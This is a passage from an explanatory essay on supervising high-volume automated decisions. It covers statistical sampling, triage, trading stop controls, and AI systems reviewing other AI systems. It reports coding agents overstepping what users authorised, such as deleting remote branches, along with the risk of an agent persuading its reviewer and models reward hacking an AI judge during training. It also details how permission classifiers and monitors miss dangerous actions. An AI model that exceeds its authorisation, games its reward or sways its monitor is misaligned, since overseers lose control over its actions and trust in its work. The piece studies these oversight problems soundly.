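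That reply is only partly convincing, because somebody still has to notice the difference. Testing the model on more past patients wouldn't reveal it, since asthmatics in those records also survived thanks to intensive care. A prospective trial might, but it could put patients at risk to discover something a doctor would spot by reading the model. Defenders of explanation also deny that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a black-box model can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

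London's argument also depends on being able to check whether the software was right. A biopsy can show whether it misread a scan, but a bank doesn't normally learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise reject, though it would expect to lose money on them. Some decisions also have to meet standards other than accuracy. A lender that refuses people because of their ethnicity breaks the law even if this improves its predictions, and detecting this requires knowing what information the model used.

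Most systems that produce millions of decisions a day act autonomously, and the medical literature offers only limited support for extending the argument to fully automated decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, though not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

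### What a random sample can show

A small random sample can put a ceiling on a system's error rate, however many decisions it makes. Suppose a reviewer checks *n* decisions drawn at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is:

> chance of finding no error = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 decisions contains no errors is just under 5%. At any higher error rate, the chance is even smaller. A reviewer who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, when a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

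The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 clean cases give the same ceiling for a system that makes a million decisions as for one that makes a billion. With 9.1 million automated decisions a day on the EU's platforms, and one-minute reviews as before, sampling would take:

| Random sample with no errors | Error rate is below | Wrong decisions still possible per day | Days of work for one reviewer |
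|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 91,000 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,100 | 8 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 910 | 83 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 83,000 |

Nine reviewers could check 3,000 decisions in a day, while reading all 9.1 million would take about 25,000 reviewers. A team of 500 could use some of the time saved to spend an hour on each of the 3,000 cases, looking up the context and perhaps contacting the user.

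A review programme can measure the error rate more precisely while covering a smaller percentage of decisions, though people often judge it by that percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* imagines an insurer whose AI raises its output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review falls from 10% to perhaps 5%. The article treats this as weakening control. But the insurer now reviews 250 decisions a week instead of 100, so a sample with no errors puts a ceiling of about 1.2% on the error rate, instead of 3%. It also leaves 4,750 decisions unread instead of 900, so it will probably miss more individual mistakes. Whether control has weakened depends on whether the review was meant to estimate the error rate or to catch individual mistakes.

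Most samples contain some errors, from which the reviewer can estimate a range for the system's error rate. If 15 of 3,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the error rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.8%. That is precise enough to tell whether the system is getting much worse, but not whether a small change helped.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches only half, finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 puts the ceiling on the error rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and if she catches 14%, the ceiling is 0.7%. Sampling reduces the number of reviewers needed, but it doesn't make a careless reviewer's results reliable.

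An average can also hide a badly treated group. Suppose a platform makes no mistakes in any language except a small one that accounts for 1% of its decisions, where it wrongly removes 10% of the posts it acts on. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, which looks excellent. To establish a ceiling of 0.1% on the error rate in each of the EU's 24 official languages, reviewers would need to check 72,000 cases, which would take one person 200 days. This is still feasible, but someone has to think of checking each language separately, and there are many other ways to divide users into groups.

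A sample also describes only the version of the system that produced it, so a sample taken before a model update may be a poor guide to decisions made afterward. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests deciding in advance which events should trigger more scrutiny, such as a change to the model or its data, a rise in complaints, or a sudden increase in how often reviewers override the system. This is more sensible than checking the same percentage of decisions every quarter, though a firm that chooses its own triggers could choose events that rarely happen.

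Random sampling is nearly useless against rare disasters. If one decision in ten million is catastrophic, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.03% chance of including one. At 9.1 million decisions a day, a catastrophic decision would occur about every 26 hours, but a daily sample of 3,000 would include one only about every nine years. Most moderation decisions can't cause a catastrophe, but software that controls medical devices or power grids can, and one such mistake might be too many. People overseeing that software have to look for the dangerous cases deliberately or make them impossible.

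### Triage

Triage means sending only some decisions to human review, chosen by risk, stakes or uncertainty. Here the aim is to correct mistakes before they do harm, so reviewers want a sample that contains as many errors as possible. The result depends on both the selection and the reviewers:

> errors caught = errors × share routed to reviewers × detection rate

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong, and its owner can afford to review 10,000. A random selection contains 1% of the decisions and therefore about 50 of the errors. Now suppose that software ranks the decisions by risk, and that the riskiest 10,000 contain 30% of the errors. Reviewers then see 1,500 of them. How many they catch depends on their detection rate, for which 14% and 80% can stand for poor and good reviewing:

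| Selection of the 10,000 cases | Errors that reach a reviewer | Caught at a 14% detection rate | Caught at an 80% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 7 | 40 |
| By risk | 1,500 | 210 | 1,200 |

In this example, ranking multiplies the number of errors caught by 30, while raising reviewers' detection rate from 14% to 80% multiplies it by less than six. But 3,500 errors still never reach a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers would leave 70% of errors in place.

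A good ranking can also make it worth reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the owner has reviewers check only the riskiest 1,000 decisions and spend ten times as long on each. If those 1,000 contain 10% of the errors and the extra time raises the detection rate from 14% to 80%, the reviewers catch 400 errors instead of 210. These numbers are invented, and extra time may not help nearly that much, but a manager who judges reviewers by how many cases they close would never find out how much it helps.

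The ranking needs some sign that a decision might be wrong, and the usual one is the system's own uncertainty. This works for mistakes the system makes with low confidence, but it puts confident mistakes at the bottom of the pile. If a credit agency has put somebody else's unpaid debts in an applicant's file, the file makes her look like a terrible borrower, and the software may refuse her with great confidence because the error in the data doesn't make the calculation look uncertain. A reviewer is then unlikely to see her case, although she is among the people who most need a review.

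A language model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists frequent misstatements of confidence, fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways in which AI agents are unreliable. A firm that reviews only the answers an agent says it is unsure about may be choosing them largely by the agent's wording, rather than by how likely they are to be wrong.

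A firm can instead train a separate model on errors that reviewers found in the past, and that model will learn to find the same kind of error. If reviewers have always missed a certain kind of mistake, the training data record those decisions as correct, so the model will steer reviewers away from them. People who want to avoid review can also learn how the ranking works. For example, a fraudster who knows that a bank checks transfers above €10,000 will send €9,900.

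Risk depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. A platform might have a 20% chance of being wrong about deleting a joke and a 1% chance of being wrong about closing a shopkeeper's account. If losing the account is a thousand times as harmful, a reviewer should check the account closure first. Someone has to decide how much worse it is, because the software's estimate of its own uncertainty doesn't measure harm.

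The best protection against a bad ranking is to keep reviewing some low-risk cases at random. In the example, 3,500 errors remain among the 990,000 unreviewed decisions, so a random thousand of those would contain three or four. That is too few to draw conclusions from, but after ten rounds reviewers could expect about 35, enough to see whether the ranking keeps missing the same kind of case. Only these reviews could show a manager that the ranking has stopped working, though she may be tempted to cancel them because they find so few errors.

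### Limits and stop controls in electronic trading

Stock trading has operated for years without anyone reading each order. Trading programs send orders in fractions of a second, so regulators must rely on automatic limits. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory control, because people restrict what the system may do before it acts.

The main American rule on this is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Some brokers had been giving customers "naked access", which let orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's own checks. Under the rule, the broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because their price or size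 is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must run these controls itself, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply, which makes it harder to leave a junior employee with all the blame.

Exchanges have circuit breakers for trouble that spreads beyond one firm. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt it again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The first threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020. A separate mechanism keeps individual shares within a price band and pauses trading for five minutes if the price gets stuck at the edge. These controls work without anyone knowing why prices moved, and they give people time to find out.

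Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, showed on 1 August 2012 what can happen when the limits aren't connected to the orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight order-routing servers when installing new software. When the market opened, customers' orders reactivated an old, unused function on that server. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

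Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block an order. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't raise an alarm or display the limits, so they had to know the limits by heart. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error connected with the fault. Nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

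Knight's engineers made things worse when they tried to fix the problem. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function then started on those too. They had the authority to intervene, but they didn't yet understand what was wrong. A stop control is valuable in this situation because it doesn't require a diagnosis. If the account had stopped trading at its $2 million limit, the engineers could have looked for the fault afterwards.

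The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the index barely moved that day. Knight's trades moved some individual shares a great deal, but its purchases and sales partly cancelled out across the market. Limits therefore have to be set at the level where the damage occurs, since they protect only against what they measure.

Other industries can copy some of this. A welfare agency whose software usually stops 200 payments a day could have the software halt automatically at 400. The agency may still be unable to review all 200, so this limit differs from capping decisions at the number reviewers can read. It would catch a sudden fault like Knight's, but not software that wrongly stops 20 payments every day for years, because the daily total would never look unusual. The agency would need to check a random sample of decisions to find those errors.

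Trading is also unusually easy to control with numerical limits. An exchange can measure price, size and exposure immediately, and it can cancel some obviously mistaken trades afterwards. There is no comparable measure of whether an employer has dismissed someone unfairly. An employer could limit how many people its software recommends for dismissal in a week, but that wouldn't make any particular recommendation fairer.

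Someone also has to decide what happens after a system is stopped. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, became confused by contradictory warnings, and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish uses the crash to show how designers give people control when they are least prepared for it. Stopping a trading program usually leaves the firm in a tolerable position, but a welfare agency should probably design its system so that payments continue after a stop, because recipients can't wait a month for rent money while engineers look for a fault.

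### The person who was wrongly refused

The main objection to supervising only the system is that a low error rate does not help an applicant whom the software wrongly refused. This objection is hard to avoid because, of the three methods Baum and Laux distinguish (live monitoring, periodic audits and limits set in advance), only live monitoring can change a particular decision before it takes effect. An audit may improve later decisions, but it comes too late for an applicant who has already been refused.

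Few supporters of system-level supervision would abolish appeals, and the obvious course is to keep them alongside the audits. Appeals also help supervisors find faults, since a hundred complaints about the same rule are good evidence that something is wrong with it. But an agency that employs fewer reviewers and relies on appeals shifts some of the work to the people it has harmed, who may have to manage without money until somebody answers.

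Supervising the system allows mistakes to be corrected even for people who never complained. If an audit finds that a rule was faulty, the agency can search its records for everyone affected and reverse those decisions together. Australia did this for the Robodebt notices, which relied on flawed calculations. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts, whether or not the person had appealed. Individual hearings could not realistically have achieved that. But the correction took a court case and several years, during which people had paid money they didn't owe, so the example supports mass correction more than it supports relying on governments to start it.

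Mass correction works only if the mistakes share a cause that someone can search for. It would help everyone whose payments stopped because of the same faulty formula, but not a user whose joke the software misread, because no list of such users exists. It also can't undo some harms. A hospital can recall every patient whose scan went through a faulty model, but some of their cancers will have spread by then.

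Supporters can still reply that a system with fewer errors leaves fewer people needing a remedy. Suppose a bank can decide a million loan applications in one of two ways. Software makes 5,000 mistakes and triage corrects 1,200, leaving 3,800 people wrongly treated. Loan officers who hear every applicant and explain every refusal make 20,000 mistakes and appeals correct 2,000, leaving 18,000. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes will choose the software. Someone who thinks each applicant is owed a hearing may still prefer the loan officers, but would have to defend that choice to the 14,200 additional people wrongly treated. The bank could also run the software and use the savings on loan officers to fund a good appeal process. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether it actually spends the money.

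## The case for using AI to review AI

Audits do little for an applicant whom a bank's software has already wrongly refused, and people can't read every refusal before it goes out. An AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that checks another AI system's decisions, could read every refusal first, and it could block a decision or pass it to a person. If the number of decisions doubles, the bank can run twice as many copies of the reviewer and still check every decision without hiring anyone.

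Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, argues for using AI to review AI in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). A single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and he thinks nobody can meaningfully supervise that one decision at a time. Instead, he says people should write the rules, decide which cases the AI reviewer must pass up to them and when the system must stop, and answer for the results. Kazim's company sells tools for governing AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also requires that the reviewer be independent of the system it checks and that people be able to inspect and reverse what the system does. Requiring reversibility alone excludes many tasks, because some mistakes, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone.

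### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users got tired of clicking "approve", and some switched the prompts off altogether. In auto mode, a second model gives or refuses permission instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

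1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can check them in the version history. Users can allow other actions in advance, but auto mode suspends permissions that it knows would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. A Claude model checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It answers only yes or no to blocking the action, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
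3. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

People set the policy by editing part of the model's instructions. The default version has more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and disabling logs. The model must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and Claude tried to delete the copies on a remote server. Auto mode would block that, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

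Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it also received the commentary and the results of earlier actions. But OpenAI found that an AI code reviewer caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run the code. Evidence that a reviewer can check may help it more than the agent's commentary does.

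Auto mode's fast filter also gives no reasons, so an auditor who later asks why it allowed a command will find only a "no".

A separate reviewer avoids a bias that affects models grading their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate computer code. When a model rated its own code in a fresh conversation, it ranked working code above faulty code in about 99% of comparisons. When it gave the rating in the same response that produced the code, the figure fell to 89%, mostly because the model rated faulty code too highly. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

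OpenAI uses a similar design for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works, a separate agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI has this agent consider the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

### Error rates

Anthropic published these results for the fast filter and for the full process:

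| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. With the fast filter alone, false alarms would reach a session's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. But the second stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can cancel blocks but not add them, and can only increase the number of harmful actions wrongly allowed.

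The 17% miss rate is the most important figure for safety, but it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for the reviewer to notice, the real miss rate is higher.

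In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change it tested did more harm than good.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. Someone who had switched off all permission prompts gains a lot of protection, while someone who read every command carefully may lose some. Anthropic wrote that it meant auto mode for the first group, and for tasks where the extra safety of manual approval isn't worth the trouble. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though some other configurations still started with manual approval. Careful users now have to choose manual approval themselves in those sessions.

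### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the new default with an experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did, and with a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety software had already flagged these sessions, and the customers had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

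These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety software flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because the agent does more in each one. The published percentages would then imply 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic gave no flagging rates with the comparison, so readers can't rule this out.

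Users also choose the mode to suit the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can check each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm, and the gap could appear even if auto mode prevents no additional harm.

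Another weakness is that the grading model may share the reviewing model's blind spots and miss harm that auto mode let through, which would make auto mode appear safer than it is. Anthropic also sells the product. On the other hand, Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, and many manual users probably do approve commands without reading them. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than ordinary manual approval, but weak evidence that it halves serious harm.

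### Rare dangers and false alarms

At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. It might be, but a reviewer that blocked harmless commands at random would also produce blocks. What matters is how many of the alarms are real:

> share of alarms that are real = (dangerous actions × detection rate) / (dangerous actions × detection rate + harmless actions × false alarm rate)

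Suppose 100 of a million reviewed actions are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the reviewer catches 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which produces about 4,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. The fast filter alone would catch ten more dangerous actions, but it would raise about 85,000 false alarms.

The 100 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

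| Dangerous actions per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | about 4,000 | 68% |

To predict whether most of a reviewer's alarms will be false, a company needs to know both the reviewer's error rates and how often its own system does something dangerous. With the same error rates, a safer system makes each alarm less likely to be real. If 100 actions per million are dangerous, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of the published rate, for half the alarms to be real.

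Even so, the AI reviewer greatly reduces the human work. At a minute per item and six hours a day, one person could read all 4,083 alarms in about 11 days, while reading the million actions would take nearly 2,800. But the person would see about 48 false alarms for each real one and might start to dismiss them all. If she recognised only half of the real ones, the two reviewers together would stop about 41 of the 100 dangerous actions.

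Auto mode mostly avoids this problem by returning blocked actions to the agent, so a false alarm usually causes one retry and requires no human attention. This works because there is often another way to write a program. A welfare agency's software has no other way to pay somebody's benefit, so a false alarm either delays the payment or sends the case to a caseworker.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

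The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. The actions auto mode fails to catch give some support to this objection. An agent that oversteps typically assumes the user would approve, and the reviewer, another Claude model, tends to miss the action because it assumes the same thing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two independent models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 81% of them by chance. The researchers therefore used a measure that subtracts the expected agreement:

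> similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The observed agreement accounts for each model's confidence, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of the test, a small Qwen model had scored 41% and a Llama model 51%, but a larger Qwen model marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's.

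Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for AI review, because people would rely on it most for the systems whose mistakes they find hardest to spot. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't establish what causes the correlations they found, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

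*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern across over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models again had more similar errors. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by only two to seven percentage points, so a reviewer from a different company may still make similar mistakes.

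Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

> effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

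Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

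The same correlation gives a rough idea of what a second AI reviewer would add to auto mode. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of dangerous actions and the correlation between their misses is *c*, then:

> share that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss about 3%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 8%. The second reviewer still halves the misses, so it may be worth having, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of nearly three.

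Newer models still seem to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, were all wrong at once 1.66 times as often as the model's accuracy and the task's difficulty would explain. Two smaller models showed no such excess.

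People also make mistakes similar to each other's, but apparently less often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that a human reviewer may add more than another model even if she is less accurate, because she will be wrong about different cases. But these studies mostly used exam questions, forecasts and games. None measured how often a reviewer misses the dangerous actions of an agent built on a similar model, which is what a company using auto mode would most like to know.

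Correlated errors also complicate the choice of which cases to pass up to people. If people see only the cases on which AI reviewers disagree, they will miss the errors that the reviewers share. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested something close to this rule by replacing one of seven AI judges' votes with the result of a separate check. In 4–3 votes, this raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When at least five judges agreed, it changed nothing, because one vote can't overturn such a majority. Checking only 4–3 votes therefore saves a lot of checking, but only 199 of the panel's 569 errors in the main test came from those votes. In the other 65%, at least five judges agreed on the wrong answer, so the rule would have missed them.

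### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than the judge, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Debate could help with shared mistakes, because one model has a reason to look for faults that the judge would otherwise overlook.

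In the most recent test, debate made human judges more accurate but not reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single model that defended one answer didn't help. The starting figure is low partly because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Still, accuracy after debate wasn't far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

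AI judges started with much higher accuracy and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but discussion among copies of a single model did not raise it.

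Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such uneven results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker judge decided. The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. One short objection takes much less computation than a full debate, and a company with many decisions to review could ask for one only on the cases its fast filter flags.

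Developers can also use debate while training a model. If an AI judge assigns the rewards, the model may learn to earn them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy didn't decline with further training as it had without the critic. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because an unrestricted critic soon won almost every debate. The limit also prevented some explanations that might have helped the judge.

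### Checking the reviewer

Somebody still has to find out how often the AI reviewer is wrong. A second AI could check the first, but the second would need checking too and would probably make some of the same mistakes, so at some point people have to test a reviewer themselves.

People can measure false alarms by reading a sample of the blocked actions. Misses are much harder to measure, because random samples seldom contain rare errors. In the example with a million actions, 17 dangerous ones remain among the roughly 996,000 that the reviewer allowed. A person would have to read about 59,000 allowed actions to expect to find one miss, which would take 163 days at the earlier rate.

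Seeded errors, known wrong decisions that testers plant in the queue, are far more efficient. If testers plant 1,000 dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 170, the miss rate for actions of that kind is probably between 15% and 19%. But testers can plant only dangers they have thought of. Khullar and colleagues add that fixed examples can make a self-checking model look better than it is in use, because much of its bias appears only when it rates an action it has just taken.

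Outside testers can at least keep a developer from tuning its system to the test. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Attacks designed to find weaknesses aren't typical of ordinary work, so the 7% can't replace the 17% miss rate on real overreaching actions.

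Neither Anthropic's design nor OpenAI's fully meets Kazim's condition that the reviewer be independent. The reviewer is a separate model or agent, but the same company makes both it and the agent being reviewed, writes the reviewer's default rules, and profits when customers let the agent being reviewed run longer. Some customers keep certain decisions for themselves. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

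## The case for limiting decisions to what people can review

Even if a company reserves some decisions for people, its agents may ask for approval more often than its staff can answer. Requests then pile up, or people approve them without looking. A fourth view is that the company should respond by delegating less. It chose how many decisions to let software make, so it can choose a lower number, much as a surgeon chooses how many operations to book for one morning.

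Hiroki Naito, who runs a Japanese company that sells advice on AI governance, makes this case in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026). He starts from three claims: people remain legally liable for what AI does, they can check only so much in a day, and economic pressure keeps increasing how much AI produces. He considers the first two fixed, and a later version of the paper calls limiting AI output the "sole variable available" for keeping losses bounded. He would cap the number of AI-assisted cases one person may approve in a day, ban batch approval, and keep the approve button inactive for a while after the result appears.

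"Sole" is too strong, because the biological limit applies to each reviewer and an organisation can hire more of them. Naito's argument also works better as advice than as a forecast. He predicts that AI will make fewer decisions on its own in high-stakes fields as it becomes more capable, yet he concedes that some firms will accept a 0.1% chance of a serious incident for the savings.

### The queue

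Suppose an agency's software sends 500 cases a day to human reviewers, who can handle 400 properly. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on governing institutions that run on AI, models the backlog with a simple rule:

> tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + new cases − review capacity (but never less than zero)

The backlog grows by 100 cases a day and reaches 3,000 after 30 days. That is 7.5 days of work, so a person whose case arrives then waits about a week for a decision. After a year, the wait is three months.

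Hiring enough reviewers to handle 500 cases a day stops the backlog from growing but leaves the 3,000 cases in place. To clear them within another 30 days, the agency needs capacity for 600 a day. Cutting the inflow to an average of exactly 400 isn't enough, because reviewers can't use a quiet Monday to finish cases that arrive on Tuesday. Random variation makes the backlog grow slowly, so a cap has to leave some spare capacity.

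The backlog also stops growing if reviewers hurry. If they normally spend six minutes on a case, cutting that to 4 minutes 48 seconds lets them finish all 500. Their manager sees that the backlog has stopped growing, but may never learn what they would have caught in the other 72 seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

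### Flow-by-Flow

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a way to keep review within capacity without first judging which submissions deserve review. An AI making that judgement would make its own mistakes, and people making it would use up the time they were trying to save.

Naito limits the argument to work where mistakes can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit. This covers patent applications, court filings and academic papers, but not a hospital's own AI-assisted diagnoses, because the hospital controls its caseload. The proposal is therefore mainly for institutions that outsiders flood with AI-written material. A bank whose own software overloads its reviewers can reduce the flow directly.

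Proper review is possible only if:

> submissions × review time per submission ≤ available review time

In the example, 500 cases at six minutes each need 50 hours a day, and the reviewers have 40. Naito proves that if the left side grows by a fixed percentage each year and the right side only by a fixed amount, the left side must eventually overtake the right. With constant capacity, this takes:

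> years until overload = ln(capacity / load) / ln(1 + growth rate)

When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years before it exceeds what they can review. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles whatever time is left. Naito therefore favors limiting submissions over adding staff.

The mathematics is elementary, as he says, and the conclusion depends on the growth continuing. He reports that researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints, and that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. These jumps don't establish an annual growth rate. An institution also never falls behind if its staff grows as fast as its workload, though it may not be able to afford that for long.

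The design has three parts:

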